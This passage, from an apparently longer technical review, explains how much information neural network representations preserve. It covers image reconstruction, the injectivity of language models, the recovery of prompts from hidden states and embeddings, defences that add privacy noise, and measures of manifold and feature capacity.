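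The images decoded from these activations looked better than one would expect from such figures, but the decoder also received "switches", which record where the maximum in each pooling region was. For the fourth pooling layer, the relative error of the images was 0.38, and replacing the activations with random ones raised it only to 0.44. Much of the visible image therefore came from the switches and the decoder's prior. The theory shows how one layer can preserve most of an image, but it doesn't show that a deep trained network does.

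### i-RevNet and the need to lose information

Another approach is to build a network that can't lose information. Jacobsen, Smeulders and Oyallon (2018), in *i-RevNet*, did this by splitting each representation into two halves, a and b. Leaving out a rearrangement step, each block computes

a′ = b

b′ = a + F(b),

where F is a small convolutional network. To undo the block, set b = a′ and then a = b′ − F(a′). If a = 3, b = 2 and F squares its input, the block gives a′ = 2 and b′ = 7. Reversing it gives b = 2 and a = 7 − 4 = 3. Squaring is not invertible, since 2 and −2 have the same square, but the block is invertible because it keeps a copy of b.

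Many networks shrink their feature maps by pooling. i-RevNet instead moves each 2 by 2 group of values into four separate channels, which makes the map smaller without discarding any values.

Jacobsen and colleagues trained two versions on ImageNet. The wider one pads the input with zeros to add channels, while the compact one keeps the number of values the same throughout.

| Network | Parameters | Classification error |
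|---|---|---|
| ResNet with 50 layers | 26 million | 24.7% |
| RevNet, a partly reversible network | 28 million | 25.2% |
| i-RevNet, wider | 181 million | 24.7% |
| i-RevNet, compact | 29 million | 26.7% |

The compact version recovered ImageNet photographs with a relative error of about three millionths, close to the limit of the computer's precision.

A network can therefore classify ImageNet well without losing information in its convolutional layers. However, the wider i-RevNet needed about seven times as many parameters as the ResNet to match its accuracy, and the compact one had an error rate 2 percentage points higher. Jacobsen and colleagues attribute the compact network's lower accuracy to its narrower early layers and expect more tuning to reduce the gap.

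The final step does lose information, because it averages each channel over all positions, applies ReLU and computes 1,000 class scores. A classifier has to treat many different images alike at some point, because they share a label. i-RevNet shows that a network can postpone this loss until the final step. It does not show that ordinary networks, which pool and have no built-in inverse, keep the same information.

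Before the final step, i-RevNet made differences between classes easier to use without erasing other differences. Simple classifiers applied to its layers became more accurate with depth, as they did in a ResNet. Around a typical photograph, the representation was also far more sensitive to some changes than to others. The 1,000 most influential directions, out of about 150,000, accounted for 80% of its total squared sensitivity.

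An injective layer can thus be almost invariant to many changes. Suppose a layer maps (p, q) to (p, 0.001q). Changing q by 1 changes the representation by only 0.001, but the exact representation still determines q. The inverse is fragile, because an error of 0.001 in the representation's second value changes the recovered q by 1.

### Recovering images from noisy representations

Onoo, Nagano and Kamitani (2025), in *Readout Representation*, measured how much noise a representation can absorb before the image becomes unrecoverable. They used 64 randomly chosen ImageNet photographs and three kinds of network: VGG19, CLIP and DINOv2, a vision transformer trained without labels. For each image and layer, the procedure was as follows:

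1. Compute the representation.
2. Add random noise until the representation is a chosen correlation distance from the original. This distance is 1 minus the correlation coefficient, and the researchers used ten levels from 0.1 to 0.99.
3. Search for an image whose representation matches the noisy one.
4. Count the image as recovered if its pixels are within a correlation distance of 0.1 of the original.

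In the third step, an untrained convolutional network generates the image, and the search adjusts that network's weights instead of the pixels. This technique, called deep image prior, favours smooth images without using training photographs.

In VGG19's lower layers, the search recovered images to within 0.1 even after noise had displaced the representation by 0.7. At that distance, the noisy representation has a correlation of only 0.3 with the original, so the noise has about ten times the variance of the original activations (1/0.3² − 1 ≈ 10).

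Onoo and colleagues summarize this tolerance as representation size. For an image x with representation f(x), it is

r = the largest distance between h and f(x), over all vectors h from which the search recovers x to within 0.1.

The table below gives the average sizes for the first convolutional layer in each of VGG19's five groups. The pixel row is a control in which the researchers added noise directly to the image, so it shows how much noise the deep image prior can remove by itself.

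| Where the noise was added | Representation size |
|---|---|
| Pixels | 0.32 |
| Group 1 | 0.81 |
| Group 2 | 0.78 |
| Group 3 | 0.73 |
| Group 4 | 0.40 |
| Group 5 | 0.11 |

The prior can't account for the sizes in the first three groups. The fourth is only slightly above the control and varied widely between images (standard deviation 0.30), and the fifth is below the control. Onoo and colleagues present their results as evidence against the idea that networks progressively discard information. The results support their claim for the early and middle layers, but recovery became much less robust in the deepest ones.

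Redundancy probably explains the large sizes. If a layer held 100 copies of one number, each with independent noise of variance 10, averaging them would reduce the noise variance to 0.1. VGG19's early layers contain many more values than the image, and layers with more dimensions generally had larger sizes. A large size therefore indicates that information is spread over many units, not that the layer holds more of it. The size also applies only to random noise, and a small displacement in a carefully chosen direction could do much more damage.

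DINOv2 gave similar results in its lower and middle layers, and CLIP did in its lower layers. But the CLIP searches were unstable and often ended at an image of a single colour. The search itself, rather than a lack of information in CLIP, may have caused these failures.

Onoo and colleagues also compared eight photographs that VGG19 classified correctly with eight that it misclassified. The correctly classified photographs had larger sizes, especially in the later layers, but the samples are small. Images of pure random noise had a size of zero in every layer. The deep image prior may have caused this, since it makes noisy images hard to produce.

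### Reconstructions from current vision encoders

Reconstructing the image with a trained decoder avoids an unstable search. In *Image Reconstruction as a Tool for Feature Analysis*, Allakhverdov, Tarasov and colleagues (2025) used one to compare SigLIP and SigLIP2, two vision encoders with the same architecture. SigLIP was trained only to match images with captions. SigLIP2 was also trained to write captions, fill in hidden parts of images and make its representations consistent with one another.

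The researchers trained the decoders on 115,000 photographs while keeping the encoders fixed. For an image of 224 by 224 pixels, the encoder's output has 14 × 14 × 768 = 150,528 values, as many as the image itself, so the encoder doesn't have to discard information to fit its output size. SigLIP2 gave better reconstructions than SigLIP at all four image sizes tested, which suggests that its additional training tasks preserve visual detail, although the training data also differed, since SigLIP used only the English part of the collection.

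The score was the cosine similarity between the CLIP or SigLIP2 representations of the original and reconstructed images. It measures how well the reconstruction keeps what those encoders detect, which may not include every visible detail. Scoring with SigLIP2 could also favour SigLIP2's own reconstructions.

Allakhverdov and colleagues also used their decoder to study equivariance. They computed representations of photographs before and after swapping red and blue, and found the rotation or reflection of the activation space that best mapped one set to the other. When they applied this map to the representation of a new photograph, the decoder produced that photograph with red and blue swapped. The map plays the same role as the ones Lenc and Vedaldi learned for flips and quarter turns.

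Reconstructing an image from the last layer alone can miss some of what the encoder has computed. *Improved Baselines with Representation Autoencoders* (2026) found that fixed vision encoders contain the fine detail needed for reconstruction, and that combining the last several layers improved the results.

### Images that only the network recognizes

Inversion can also reveal images that a network treats as equivalent but people do not. *MAME*, a paper on finding such images using human feedback, defines metamers as physically different inputs that a system processes as equivalent.

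In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) generated metamers with a search like Mahendran and Vedaldi's, but without a penalty for unnatural images. They started from noise and adjusted it to match a photograph's representation at a chosen layer. They kept a result only if its representation was far closer to the photograph's than would be expected by chance and the network gave both images the same label. People then assigned each image to one of 16 categories.

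People recognized most metamers from the early layers of ten standard vision networks, but their accuracy fell to near chance for metamers from the last layers. Many of these late metamers looked like noise. Networks trained without labels gave similar results, as did two networks trained to recognize spoken words. Other networks also usually failed to recognize a standard network's late metamers, so many of the invariances were specific to one network and not required by the task.

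Adding a smoothness penalty made the metamers easier to recognize, though still much harder than photographs. Feather and colleagues argue that such penalties hide differences between networks and people, and therefore left them out of the main experiments. Training networks to resist adversarial changes helped more. But among 25 networks trained this way, the more robust ones did not have significantly more recognizable metamers (correlation 0.31).

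A network can pass the test without perceiving images as people do. One that only copied its input would pass perfectly, because its only metamer for a photograph would be the photograph itself.

A layer can have unrecognizable metamers and still allow good reconstructions from a decoder, because the decoder only has to choose among images that look like photographs. Suppose a layer keeps only the sum of two neighbouring pixels, and the sum is 1. Neighbouring pixels in photographs usually have similar values, so a decoder would predict 0.5 for each and usually be nearly right. A search without a prior could just as well return 0 and 1, and doing this all over the image would produce noise.

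## Invertibility of language models: recovering the exact text

Text consists of tokens from a fixed list, so a reconstruction of it can be exactly right, whereas a reconstructed photograph is nearly always approximate. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that a standard language model almost certainly gives every possible prompt a different representation. They also built an algorithm that exactly recovered every prompt they tested from its hidden states, the vectors that a layer produces for each token.

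A blog post, also titled *Language models are injective and hence invertible*, reports that thousands of people replied with screenshots of ChatGPT giving the same answer to different prompts. The screenshots don't contradict the theorem, which concerns the vector from which the model computes its answer. Two different vectors can both lead to "yes". Many steps inside a transformer also map different vectors to the same one, but the theorem only requires that different prompts never produce the same vector.

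### Why two prompts almost never collide

The theorem applies to transformers in which each token receives information only from itself and earlier tokens, with a finite vocabulary and a maximum prompt length. Let r(s; θ) be the final vector for the last token of prompt s, where θ stands for all the model's weights. If the weights start at random and go through any fixed number of training steps, then with probability one

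s ≠ s′ implies r(s; θ) ≠ r(s′; θ).

With the prompts held fixed, the proof concerns the weights that would make them collide. Its first premise is that the model is a real-analytic function of its weights. A function is real-analytic if it equals a convergent power series near every point. For example, eˣ = 1 + x + x²/2 + x³/6 + ⋯. Sums, products and compositions of real-analytic functions are also real-analytic, and so are quotients whose denominator is never zero. A transformer with smooth activation functions uses only operations of these kinds.

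A real-analytic function that is not zero everywhere can't be zero throughout any region. Its zeros form a set of measure zero, which means a set with no length on a line, no area on a plane and no volume in space. For example, a line on a sheet of paper has measure zero because it has no area. A point chosen at random on the sheet could fall exactly on the line, but the probability of this is zero.

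Suppose a model has only two weights, p and q, and its tokens "a" and "b" have the values 1 and 2. It represents a two-token prompt as p times the first value plus q times the second, so "a b" is represented as p + 2q and "b a" as 2p + q. These differ by |p − q|, so the two prompts have the same representation only on the line p = q. Random weights fall on that line with probability zero.

ReLU, which is not real-analytic, shows why the premise matters. If the model represented a single token of value x as ReLU(px), every negative p would send both "a" and "b" to 0. Negative values make up half the line, so random weights could easily cause a collision. Nikolaou and colleagues found that all 18 well-known language models they surveyed use real-analytic activation functions. But the survey covered only activation functions. Mixtral, one of the 18, also sends each token to a few of several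 MLPs, and switching between MLPs is not analytic.

The second premise is that at least one setting of the weights separates the two prompts. Without it, they might collide for all weights. If the small model multiplied p by the sum of the two values, "a b" and "b a" would both give 3p whatever p was. One separating setting rules this out, because the difference is then not zero everywhere. Nikolaou and colleagues show how to construct one:

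- If the prompts differ in their last token or in length, set the weights so that the final vector is just the last token's own vector plus the information about its position.
- If they differ earlier, make the attention part copy information from the first position where they differ to the last position.

Each pair of prompts therefore collides only on a set of parameter values with measure zero. There are finitely many pairs, so the union of these sets also has measure zero. Random initialization from a continuous distribution, such as a bell curve, avoids them all with probability one.

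Training would undo this if it pushed many different starting weights onto the collision set. A step of gradient descent replaces θ with θ − η∇L(θ), where L is the loss and η is the step size. If the loss is θ²/2 for a single weight, the step gives (1 − η)θ. A step size of 1 would send every starting value to 0, while a step size of 0.1 would shrink the range of values by a tenth. Nikolaou and colleagues proved that with step sizes between 0 and 1, gradient descent on the full model can stretch and bend a region of weights but can't flatten it into a set of measure zero. The trained weights therefore also avoid the collision set with probability one.

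Real training differs somewhat from this description. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (von Strauss, 2025) extends the argument to other smooth optimizers, including Adam, but not to training that clips gradients or uses low-precision updates. Someone could also build a collision deliberately, for example by giving two tokens identical vectors.

The theorem holds before the first training step, so we can't infer anything from injectivity about what a model has learned. Injectivity also doesn't make the information easy to use. Nikolaou and colleagues argue that a probe can't fail because the information is missing. That is correct for the idealized model, but the information may be as unreadable to a probe as the encrypted photograph was.

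### Recovering the text one token at a time

The recovery algorithm, SIPIT, relies on the fact that a hidden state depends only on its own token and earlier ones. Take a vocabulary of three tokens, "a", "b" and "c", and suppose the hidden prompt is "a b". The vectors below are invented:

| | If the token is "a" | If it is "b" | If it is "c" | Observed state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position 1 | (2, 1) | (0, 3) | (1, −1) | (2, 1) |
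| Position 2, after "a" | (1, 2) | (3, 0) | (0, 1) | (3, 0) |

At position 1, the algorithm runs the model on each candidate and finds that only "a" produces the observed state. It then keeps "a" fixed and tries each candidate at position 2, where only "b" matches. This takes at most 3 + 3 = 6 tests.

The algorithm needs the hidden state at every position and the model's weights up to the chosen layer. With only the second state, it could not confirm "a" before moving on, and might have to try all nine two-token prompts. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so recovering a 20-token prompt takes at most about a million tests if every state is available. With only the last state, the algorithm might have to try all of the roughly 10⁹⁴ possible prompts. By the theorem, the last state alone identifies the prompt, but Nikolaou and colleagues leave an efficient way of recovering the prompt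 from it to future work.

To avoid trying the whole vocabulary, SIPIT treats the unknown token's input vector as adjustable and moves it in the direction that brings the predicted state closer to the observed one. It then tests the nearest token it has not yet tried. All the prompts below were recovered exactly:

| Model | Number of prompts | Tokens in each | Mean time per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
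| GPT-2 Small | 100 | 20 | 28 seconds |
| GPT-2, Wikipedia text | 50 | 100 | 129 seconds |
| Mistral 7B, 4-bit weights | 50 | 10 | 112 seconds |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 4-bit weights | 50 | 10 | 549 seconds |

Trying tokens in random order also recovered the 20-token prompts, but took 3,890 seconds on average. In the two larger models, SIPIT tested only about 0.2% of the vocabulary for each token. Nikolaou and colleagues present the 4-bit results as evidence that the method tolerates noise. However, if the same 4-bit model produced both the observed and the candidate states, they would still match exactly, so the experiment would not test tolerance to noise.

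Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, ran the published code on another 100 prompts of ten tokens each. The code again recovered every prompt from GPT-2 Small, taking 0.65 seconds per token. They also tried a variant that finishes adjusting the input vector before it tests any real tokens. With its most thorough settings, this variant recovered 96% of the same prompts and took 30.6 seconds per token.

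The variant's errors were mostly on common words and punctuation, such as "the", "of" and commas. The input vectors of these tokens lie close together, so a small error in the search can select the wrong one. Names, technical terms and digits, often the most sensitive parts of a text, were easier to recover. An attacker who didn't know the original text could also tell whether the recovery had worked, because after a wrong token the total mismatch between predicted and observed states was roughly ten billion times as large as in a correct recovery.

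### Searching for collisions

Nikolaou and colleagues also looked for collisions directly. They collected 100,000 prompts from Wikipedia, other web text and computer code, and compared the last-token vectors of all pairs, about five billion in total. The models came from six families: GPT-2, Gemma 3, Llama 3.1, Mistral, Phi-4 and TinyStories. They used a distance of one in a million (0.000001) as the threshold for a collision and found none. The smallest distances in four of the models were:

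| Model | First layer | Middle layer | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.001 | 0.129 | 0.620 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.002 | 0.187 | 1.274 |
| Phi-4-mini | 0.014 | 1.336 | 9.020 |
| TinyStories 33M | 0.029 | 1.434 | 2.793 |

Even the smallest is 1,000 times the threshold. The closest pairs the researchers inspected were nearly identical pieces of code, often differing only in blank lines at the end.

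A second test started with the ten prompts that had the closest representations, appended each vocabulary token in turn to each prompt, and compared the results. For Gemma 3 1B, this produced 343 billion pairs, again without a collision. A third test used 10,000 different passages, each followed by "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy". The next word was always "dog", but the last-layer vectors in Mistral 7B were at least 3.494 apart.

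These tests cover a tiny fraction of the possible prompts. The blog post calls the threshold somewhat arbitrary and treats the results as a sanity check on the theory. The distances are also hard to compare between layers because the vectors get longer with depth. When von Strauss divided the distances by the average vector length in each layer, the separation between prompts stayed roughly stable, so most of the apparent growth is a change of scale.

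### Rounding

The theorem treats weights and activations as real numbers with unlimited precision, but computers round them, which can make different prompts collide by producing the same final vector. GPT-2 Small accepts up to 1,024 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,257, so there are 50,257¹⁰²⁴, or about 10⁴⁸¹⁴, prompts of that length. Its final vector has 768 numbers, which at 16 bits each allow at most 2¹²²⁸⁸, or about 10³⁶⁹⁹, different vectors, so many prompts must share one. Nearly all of these prompts are gibberish, so tests on ordinary text are unlikely to find the collisions. At 32 bits there are more possible vectors than prompts, so this argument no longer proves that any collide.

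How much rounding is safe depends on the smallest distance between representations, called the margin. Suppose two representations are 1 apart. If each moves by 0.4, they stay at least 0.2 apart, but if each moves by 0.5 they can meet in the middle. von Strauss proves that half the margin is the exact limit in general. Rounding a number to the nearest multiple of δ moves it by at most δ/2, so rounding a vector of d numbers moves it by at most √d × δ/2. With a margin of m, collisions are therefore impossible if

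δ < m / √d.

Llama 3.1 8B has vectors of 4,096 numbers, and the smallest last-layer distance in the table above was 0.620. Among those prompts, any rounding step below 0.620/√4096 ≈ 0.0097 is safe. A larger step may be safe too, since the formula assumes the worst case.

von Strauss tested this by rounding the activations of Llama 3 and Qwen models on a pool of 100,000 texts. There were no collisions at 8 bits. At 4 bits, the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B had 1,713 colliding pairs, concentrated in the deeper layers. The method set the rounding step from the largest activation in each layer, so a few extreme values could make it very coarse for all the others. A finer scheme might cause fewer collisions.

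Nikolaou and colleagues found no collisions in 4-bit models, but they rounded only the weights, not the activations, so the models still produced finely graded vectors. They write that rounding the weights more than doubled the smallest distances, but their figures for 4-bit weights show that the distances grew by factors of only 1.5 and 1.8 in two of the three models.

### Noise

Two representations can be distinct but too close to tell apart in practice. SIPIT's guarantee fails once the error in a hidden state reaches half the distance between the states of the two closest candidate tokens. Some tokens may be especially hard to separate. *TIDE* (2026) reports that the hidden states of different rare tokens can become nearly indistinguishable, and that in a one-billion-parameter Llama model this was worse for numbers, even in the last layer.

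Companies that store hidden states could also add noise to them to protect the original prompts. Bell (2026), in *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle*, added noise to a single hidden state and tested whether an attacker could pick out the original prompt from a large set. None of the 1,536 kinds of Gaussian noise tested gave both moderate privacy and moderately accurate predictions.

In Mistral 7B, noise limited to 128 directions in the activation space cut an attacker's success at identifying the prompt to 7%, compared with 93% to 95% for other noise that damaged the model's predictions about as much. An attacker who knew the noise was limited to those directions, and gave them little weight, identified the prompt every time. The first attack therefore usually failed because it was weak, not because the noise had removed the information needed to identify the prompt.

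Noise spread over every coordinate worked better. Bell added more noise to the coordinates that had less influence on the model's predictions, and no attack then succeeded more than 0.1% of the time in any of 32 combinations of model and layer. A separate attack that used the hidden states at all positions, as SIPIT does, recovered 94% of prompts from GPT-2 without noise and none with it. The noise also made the model's predictions less accurate.

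### Recovering text from a single vector

Badger (2026), in *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language*, writes that typical language models are not invertible in the strict sense. The disagreement with Nikolaou and colleagues is mostly about definitions, of which Badger gives three:

- In the strict sense, every possible output must come from exactly one input. Transformers fail because steps such as normalization map different vectors to the same one.
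- For a finite set of inputs, each must give a different output. Badger agrees that language models almost always pass this test.
- In the practical sense, someone must be able to find a method that recovers the inputs with a reasonable amount of computing. Badger sets the limit at about 24 hours on one H100, a processor widely used for AI.

To test the third, Badger froze a language model and trained a decoder to reconstruct a text from the final vector of its last token. The table shows the percentage of tokens that the decoder recovered correctly from ordinary web text:

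| Model | 16 tokens | 64 tokens | 256 tokens | 512 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT large | 40.2% | 11.6% | 6.6% | 6.0% |
| Llama, 1 billion parameters | 34.8% | 11.2% | 6.0% | 5.3% |
| Qwen 3, 0.6 billion parameters | 35.7% | 12.7% | 6.6% | 5.6% |

Training a small transformer to predict the next token hardly improved recovery of its input text. On texts of 512 tokens, the decoder recovered 4.7% of tokens from an untrained network and 5.0% from a trained one. An autoencoder of similar design, trained to reproduce the text, reached 43.3%, so a single vector of that size can hold much more recoverable information. Badger suggests that predicting one token usually requires only a few of the earlier ones, so training does little to preserve the rest in an accessible form.

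The experiment measures only what this decoder could extract from the vectors, which is not enough to support Badger's conclusion that they contain little information about the input. It can also underestimate what a decoder could extract. When Badger froze the autoencoder and trained a new decoder for it, the new decoder reached only 33.5% accuracy, although the original had reached 43.3% from the same vectors. It is more accurate to say that the experiment measures V-information, which can be low for any decoder that is practical to train even when a vector identifies a text uniquely.

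Recovery works better on short texts and on models built to summarize a text in one vector. Search systems store these vectors, called embeddings, and many are designed to place texts with similar meanings close together. The theorem doesn't cover every embedding model, since some let each token receive information from later ones. In 2023 John Morris and other researchers introduced vec2text, which trains one network to guess the text and another to correct the guess. The second network repeatedly compares the guess's embedding with the target embedding and revises the text. At its best, vec2text exactly recovered 92% of 32-token texts.

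Elaasar and Lopes (2026), in *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, adapted vec2text to two commercial embedding models and compared them with GTR-base, one of the models in the original study. They used texts of 60 to 80 characters and allowed up to five corrections. These are the percentages of texts recovered exactly, ignoring capital letters and surrounding spaces:

| Embedding model | Health-related instructions | General instructions |
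|---|---|---|
| OpenAI text-embedding-3-small | 47.4% | 24.5% |
| Mistral mistral-embed | 31.6% | 18.5% |
| GTR-base | 14.8% | 11.1% |

The rates are not directly comparable with the earlier 92% because the texts and search settings differed. Health-related instructions may have been easier to recover because many follow patterns such as "What are the symptoms of…", which a decoder can learn to fill in. Short pieces of code were the hardest. Many failed reconstructions were still close to the original, but Elaasar and Lopes did not measure how often they preserved names, numbers or other sensitive details.

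Newer attacks need less preparation. *Embedding Inference Attack* (2026) describes ALGEN, which trains a text generator on the attacker's own embeddings and then learns a linear map from the target's embeddings to the attacker's. Zero2Text requires no training beforehand. A language model generates candidate sentences, and the attacker submits them to the target embedding model to learn how its embeddings relate to the attacker's own. The attacker uses this relationship to choose the best candidates, without access to the target model's weights or hidden states.

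## Capacity: how much a representation can hold apart

With unlimited precision, even a single unit could give every possible input its own value. The number of different representations therefore says little about how much a layer can usefully hold, and measures of capacity add a further requirement. The word "capacity" has three main meanings:

| Measure | What it counts | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
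| Manifold capacity | How many objects per unit a plane can sort into two arbitrary groups | The weights and the inputs chosen for each object |
| Feature capacity | The share of a dimension that one feature has | The feature directions, which the weights fix |
| Memorization capacity | How many bits about its training data a model can store per parameter | The architecture and the training procedure, tested on random data |

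None of these is the nuclear-norm capacity of Tsai and Cox, which measures how varied a unit's invariant stimuli are.

### Separating objects with a plane

A layer's representations of a cup photographed from many angles together form the cup's object manifold. Chung, Lee and Sompolinsky (2017), in *Classification and Geometry of General Perceptual Manifolds*, asked how many such manifolds a layer can hold before a linear classifier fails to separate them. They label each whole manifold +1 or −1 at random and look for a plane through the origin with all the +1 manifolds on one side and all the −1 manifolds on the other. With P manifolds and N units, the manifold capacity is the largest ratio P/N at which such a plane almost always exists.

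Suppose first that each manifold is a single point, as it would be in a layer that is perfectly invariant to the viewing angle. There are 2^P ways to label P points. If the points are in general position, meaning that no N of them lie in the same plane through the origin, the number of labellings that a plane can separate is

2 × [C(P−1, 0) + C(P−1, 1) + ⋯ + C(P−1, N−1)],

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. With two units and four points, this gives 2 × (1 + 3) = 8 of the 16 labellings, or half. The proportion is always half when P = 2N, and in large layers it changes sharply around that value. With 100 units, a plane can separate more than 99.9% of the labellings of 150 points but fewer than 0.1% of the labellings of 250. The capacity for points is therefore 2 per unit.

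Invariance alone doesn't guarantee this capacity. In a layer of dead units, all the manifolds are the same point, so no plane can separate even two of them.

At the other extreme, each manifold extends without limit in D directions. A plane can keep such a manifold on one side only by running parallel to all D directions, which uses up D dimensions per manifold. This leaves N − PD dimensions for separating P points, so the limit is P = 2(N − PD), or

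P/N = 2/(1 + 2D).

For D = 10, the capacity is 2/21, or about 0.095. A layer of 1,000 units could separate about 95 of these manifolds, compared with 2,000 points.

### Radius and dimension

Real manifolds fall between these extremes. To describe their size, Chung and colleagues used the fact that the best separating plane depends on at most one point from each manifold, called its anchor point. This is roughly the point that comes closest to the plane. Relabelling the other objects tilts the plane and moves the anchor point, so each manifold has a whole distribution of anchor points. Two numbers summarize it:

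- The radius R is the typical distance of the anchor points from the manifold's centre, relative to the centre's distance from the origin.
- The dimension D_M is, roughly, the number of directions over which the anchor points spread.

For manifolds that are not too small, the capacity is approximately

(1 + 1/R²) / D_M.

A radius of 2 and a dimension of 50 give a capacity of 1.25/50 = 0.025. Halving the dimension doubles this to 0.05, while halving the radius raises it to 0.04. A layer can therefore have a fairly high capacity without being invariant, if the changes within each object stay in a few directions. The formula fails for very small manifolds because it grows without limit as R approaches zero, but the true capacity can't exceed 2.

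Chung and colleagues derived their results for large layers and randomly oriented manifolds. *Simplified derivations for high-dimensional convex learning problems* (2024) repeats the calculation with a more complete method and gets the same capacity.

### Capacity across the layers of a network

*Separability and geometry of object manifolds in deep neural networks* (Cohen, Chung and colleagues, 2020) extended the theory to correlated manifolds and applied it to AlexNet and VGG-16. In one experiment, each manifold consisted of the top-scoring 10% of photographs in an ImageNet class. In AlexNet, the average dimension fell from above 80 for the raw pixels to about 20 in the last layer before the class scores, and the average radius fell from above 1.4 to 0.8. According to the formula, a manifold with these average values would increase in capacity from about 0.02 to 0.13.

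The lower dimension accounted for most of the increase. The researchers replaced each manifold with a ball of the same dimension but kept the radius at its value for the pixels. These balls had 90% of the full capacity in the early layers and 55% in the last ones. Capacity increased only slightly for balls with the measured radius but the original dimension.

The capacity also depends on the number of photographs in each manifold. If each manifold consists of M unrelated images, a plane has to separate M × P points, so the capacity is 2/M, which is 0.02 for 100 images and 0.002 for 1,000. Cohen and colleagues therefore compared real classes with shuffled ones, in which they assigned the photographs to classes at random. The two had similar capacities for the pixels, but in the last layers the real classes had about ten times the capacity of the shuffled ones.

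Untrained networks showed very little improvement from layer to layer, so the increase came mainly from training. The random networks of Tsai and Cox could not provide this evidence. Training also made the centres of different manifolds less correlated, whereas the correlations stayed high in untrained networks.

Cohen and colleagues also made manifolds by shifting or shearing a single photograph. For the largest shifts or shears, capacity rose almost a hundredfold between the pixels and the last layer.

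Because manifold capacity is measured with random labels, it tests arbitrary groupings of objects, most of which are not useful in practice. A layer that places all animals close together makes it easier to separate animals from vehicles, but this lowers manifold capacity. Random labels also put about half the objects in each group, while recognizing a cup means separating one object from all the others. Chung and colleagues found that such unbalanced labels can greatly increase the capacity, but only if the manifolds are small enough.

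### Kinds of feature learning

A network can improve at a task with little change to its features (lazy learning) or by developing features suited to the task (rich learning). Chou, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Feature Learning beyond the Lazy-Rich Dichotomy*, tested whether manifold capacity can distinguish the two. They varied a scale factor that moves training from lazy to rich and measured the capacity of the last layer on test data. Richer training produced higher capacity in small networks trained on artificial data, and in VGG-11 and ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. Accuracy was less useful for distinguishing lazy from rich learning because it improved during both.

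Chou and colleagues also proved that, for large two-layer networks trained with one step of gradient descent, a larger step produces richer learning and higher capacity, and that accuracy rises with capacity.

A researcher can measure capacity directly by projecting the P manifolds onto n random directions and finding the smallest n at which a plane can still usually separate them. The capacity is P divided by that n. The formula that Chou and colleagues print instead divides P by the sum of the probabilities of success at every n. That would assign higher capacity to manifolds that are harder to separate, so it is probably a misprint for the sum of the probabilities of failure.

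Radius and dimension show differences that capacity alone does not. Both shrank as training went from lazy to moderately rich. In still richer training, the dimension kept falling but the radius grew.

In another example, recurrent networks, which process an input step by step, were trained on simple decision tasks. Networks with low-rank starting weights, which have a simpler pattern of connections, began with less capacity than networks with high-rank ones but ended with about the same, so they gained more during training. They also ended with larger radii and lower dimensions. Final capacity alone would not show either difference.

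Very rich learning made features less useful for new classes. Chou and colleagues trained networks on the ten classes of CIFAR-10, then fitted linear probes for the 100 classes of CIFAR-100. As the original training became richer, the probes first became more accurate and then much less accurate, while accuracy on CIFAR-10 did not fall in this way. Manifold capacity for the CIFAR-100 classes also fell, which shows that it depends on the data as well as the weights.

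The fall in capacity came with a larger radius and stronger alignment between the manifolds' centres and their directions of variation in VGG-11, and with a higher dimension in ResNet-18. Chou and colleagues explain the failure by these changes. But the geometry largely determines the capacity, so the changes describe how the classes became harder to separate without showing why training had this effect.

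### One feature's share of a dimension

Manifold capacity requires groups of inputs. Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, studied a capacity that requires only the vectors with which a layer encodes its features. If w_i is the vector for feature i, the feature's capacity is

C_i = (w_i · w_i)² / Σ_j (w_i · w_j)²,

where the sum covers all the features, including i itself. The result is 1 if w_i is perpendicular to every other vector, and it falls as the others overlap with w_i. A feature whose vector is zero has a capacity of 0. Elhage and colleagues used the same quantity under the name "feature dimensionality".

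Suppose a layer has one dimension and encodes two features in opposite directions, as 1 and −1. Each has a capacity of

1² / (1² + (−1)²) = 1/2.

The three colours in the earlier example have arrows of length 1 at 120 degrees to one another, in two dimensions. The product of any two different arrows is −1/2, so each colour has a capacity of

1 / (1 + 1/4 + 1/4) = 2/3.

The three capacities add up to 2, the number of dimensions. Scherlis and colleagues proved that the total can never exceed this number.

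The measure also distinguishes superposition from a rotation of the coordinates, because rotating two perpendicular features by 45 degrees leaves each with a capacity of 1.

### A whole dimension, a share or nothing

When there are more features than dimensions, some have to share or go unrepresented. Scherlis and colleagues worked out the best division for a small network whose task is to compute

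y = v₁x₁² + v₂x₂² + ⋯,

where x_i is the strength of feature i and v_i is its importance. The network has fewer units than features. Each unit squares a weighted sum of the features, and the output is the sum of the units plus a constant. The features are independent, with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1.

The best division depends on the kurtosis k, which here is the average of x⁴. It is 3 for a bell curve and higher for a feature that is usually absent but occasionally strong. When k is above 3, the best capacity for each feature is

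C_i = [(k − 1)v_i/λ − 2] / (k − 3),

with negative results replaced by 0 and results above 1 replaced by 1. The threshold λ takes whatever value makes the capacities add up to the number of dimensions. A feature gets a whole dimension if its importance is at least λ, and nothing if its importance is no more than 2λ/(k − 1). When k is 3 or less, sharing brings no benefit, and the most important features each get a whole dimension.

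Here are four invented features in two dimensions. For k = 11, λ is 1.

| Feature | Importance | Capacity when k = 11 | Capacity when k is below 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.2 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 0.7 | 0.625 | 1 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.375 | 0 |
| D | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |

A kurtosis of 11 would fit a feature that is absent about 84% of the time and otherwise takes a value spread evenly around zero. The kurtosis of such a feature falls below 3 when it is present more than 60% of the time.

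Rare features are better suited to sharing a dimension because two overlapping features interfere only when both are present. When features are rare, giving a feature the first part of a dimension reduces the error more than giving it the last part, so it is worth dividing the dimension between two features. When features are common, the last part reduces the error more, so it is better to give one feature the whole dimension and leave the other out. Dravid and colleagues suggested that selectivity changes with model size because of a similar competition for units.

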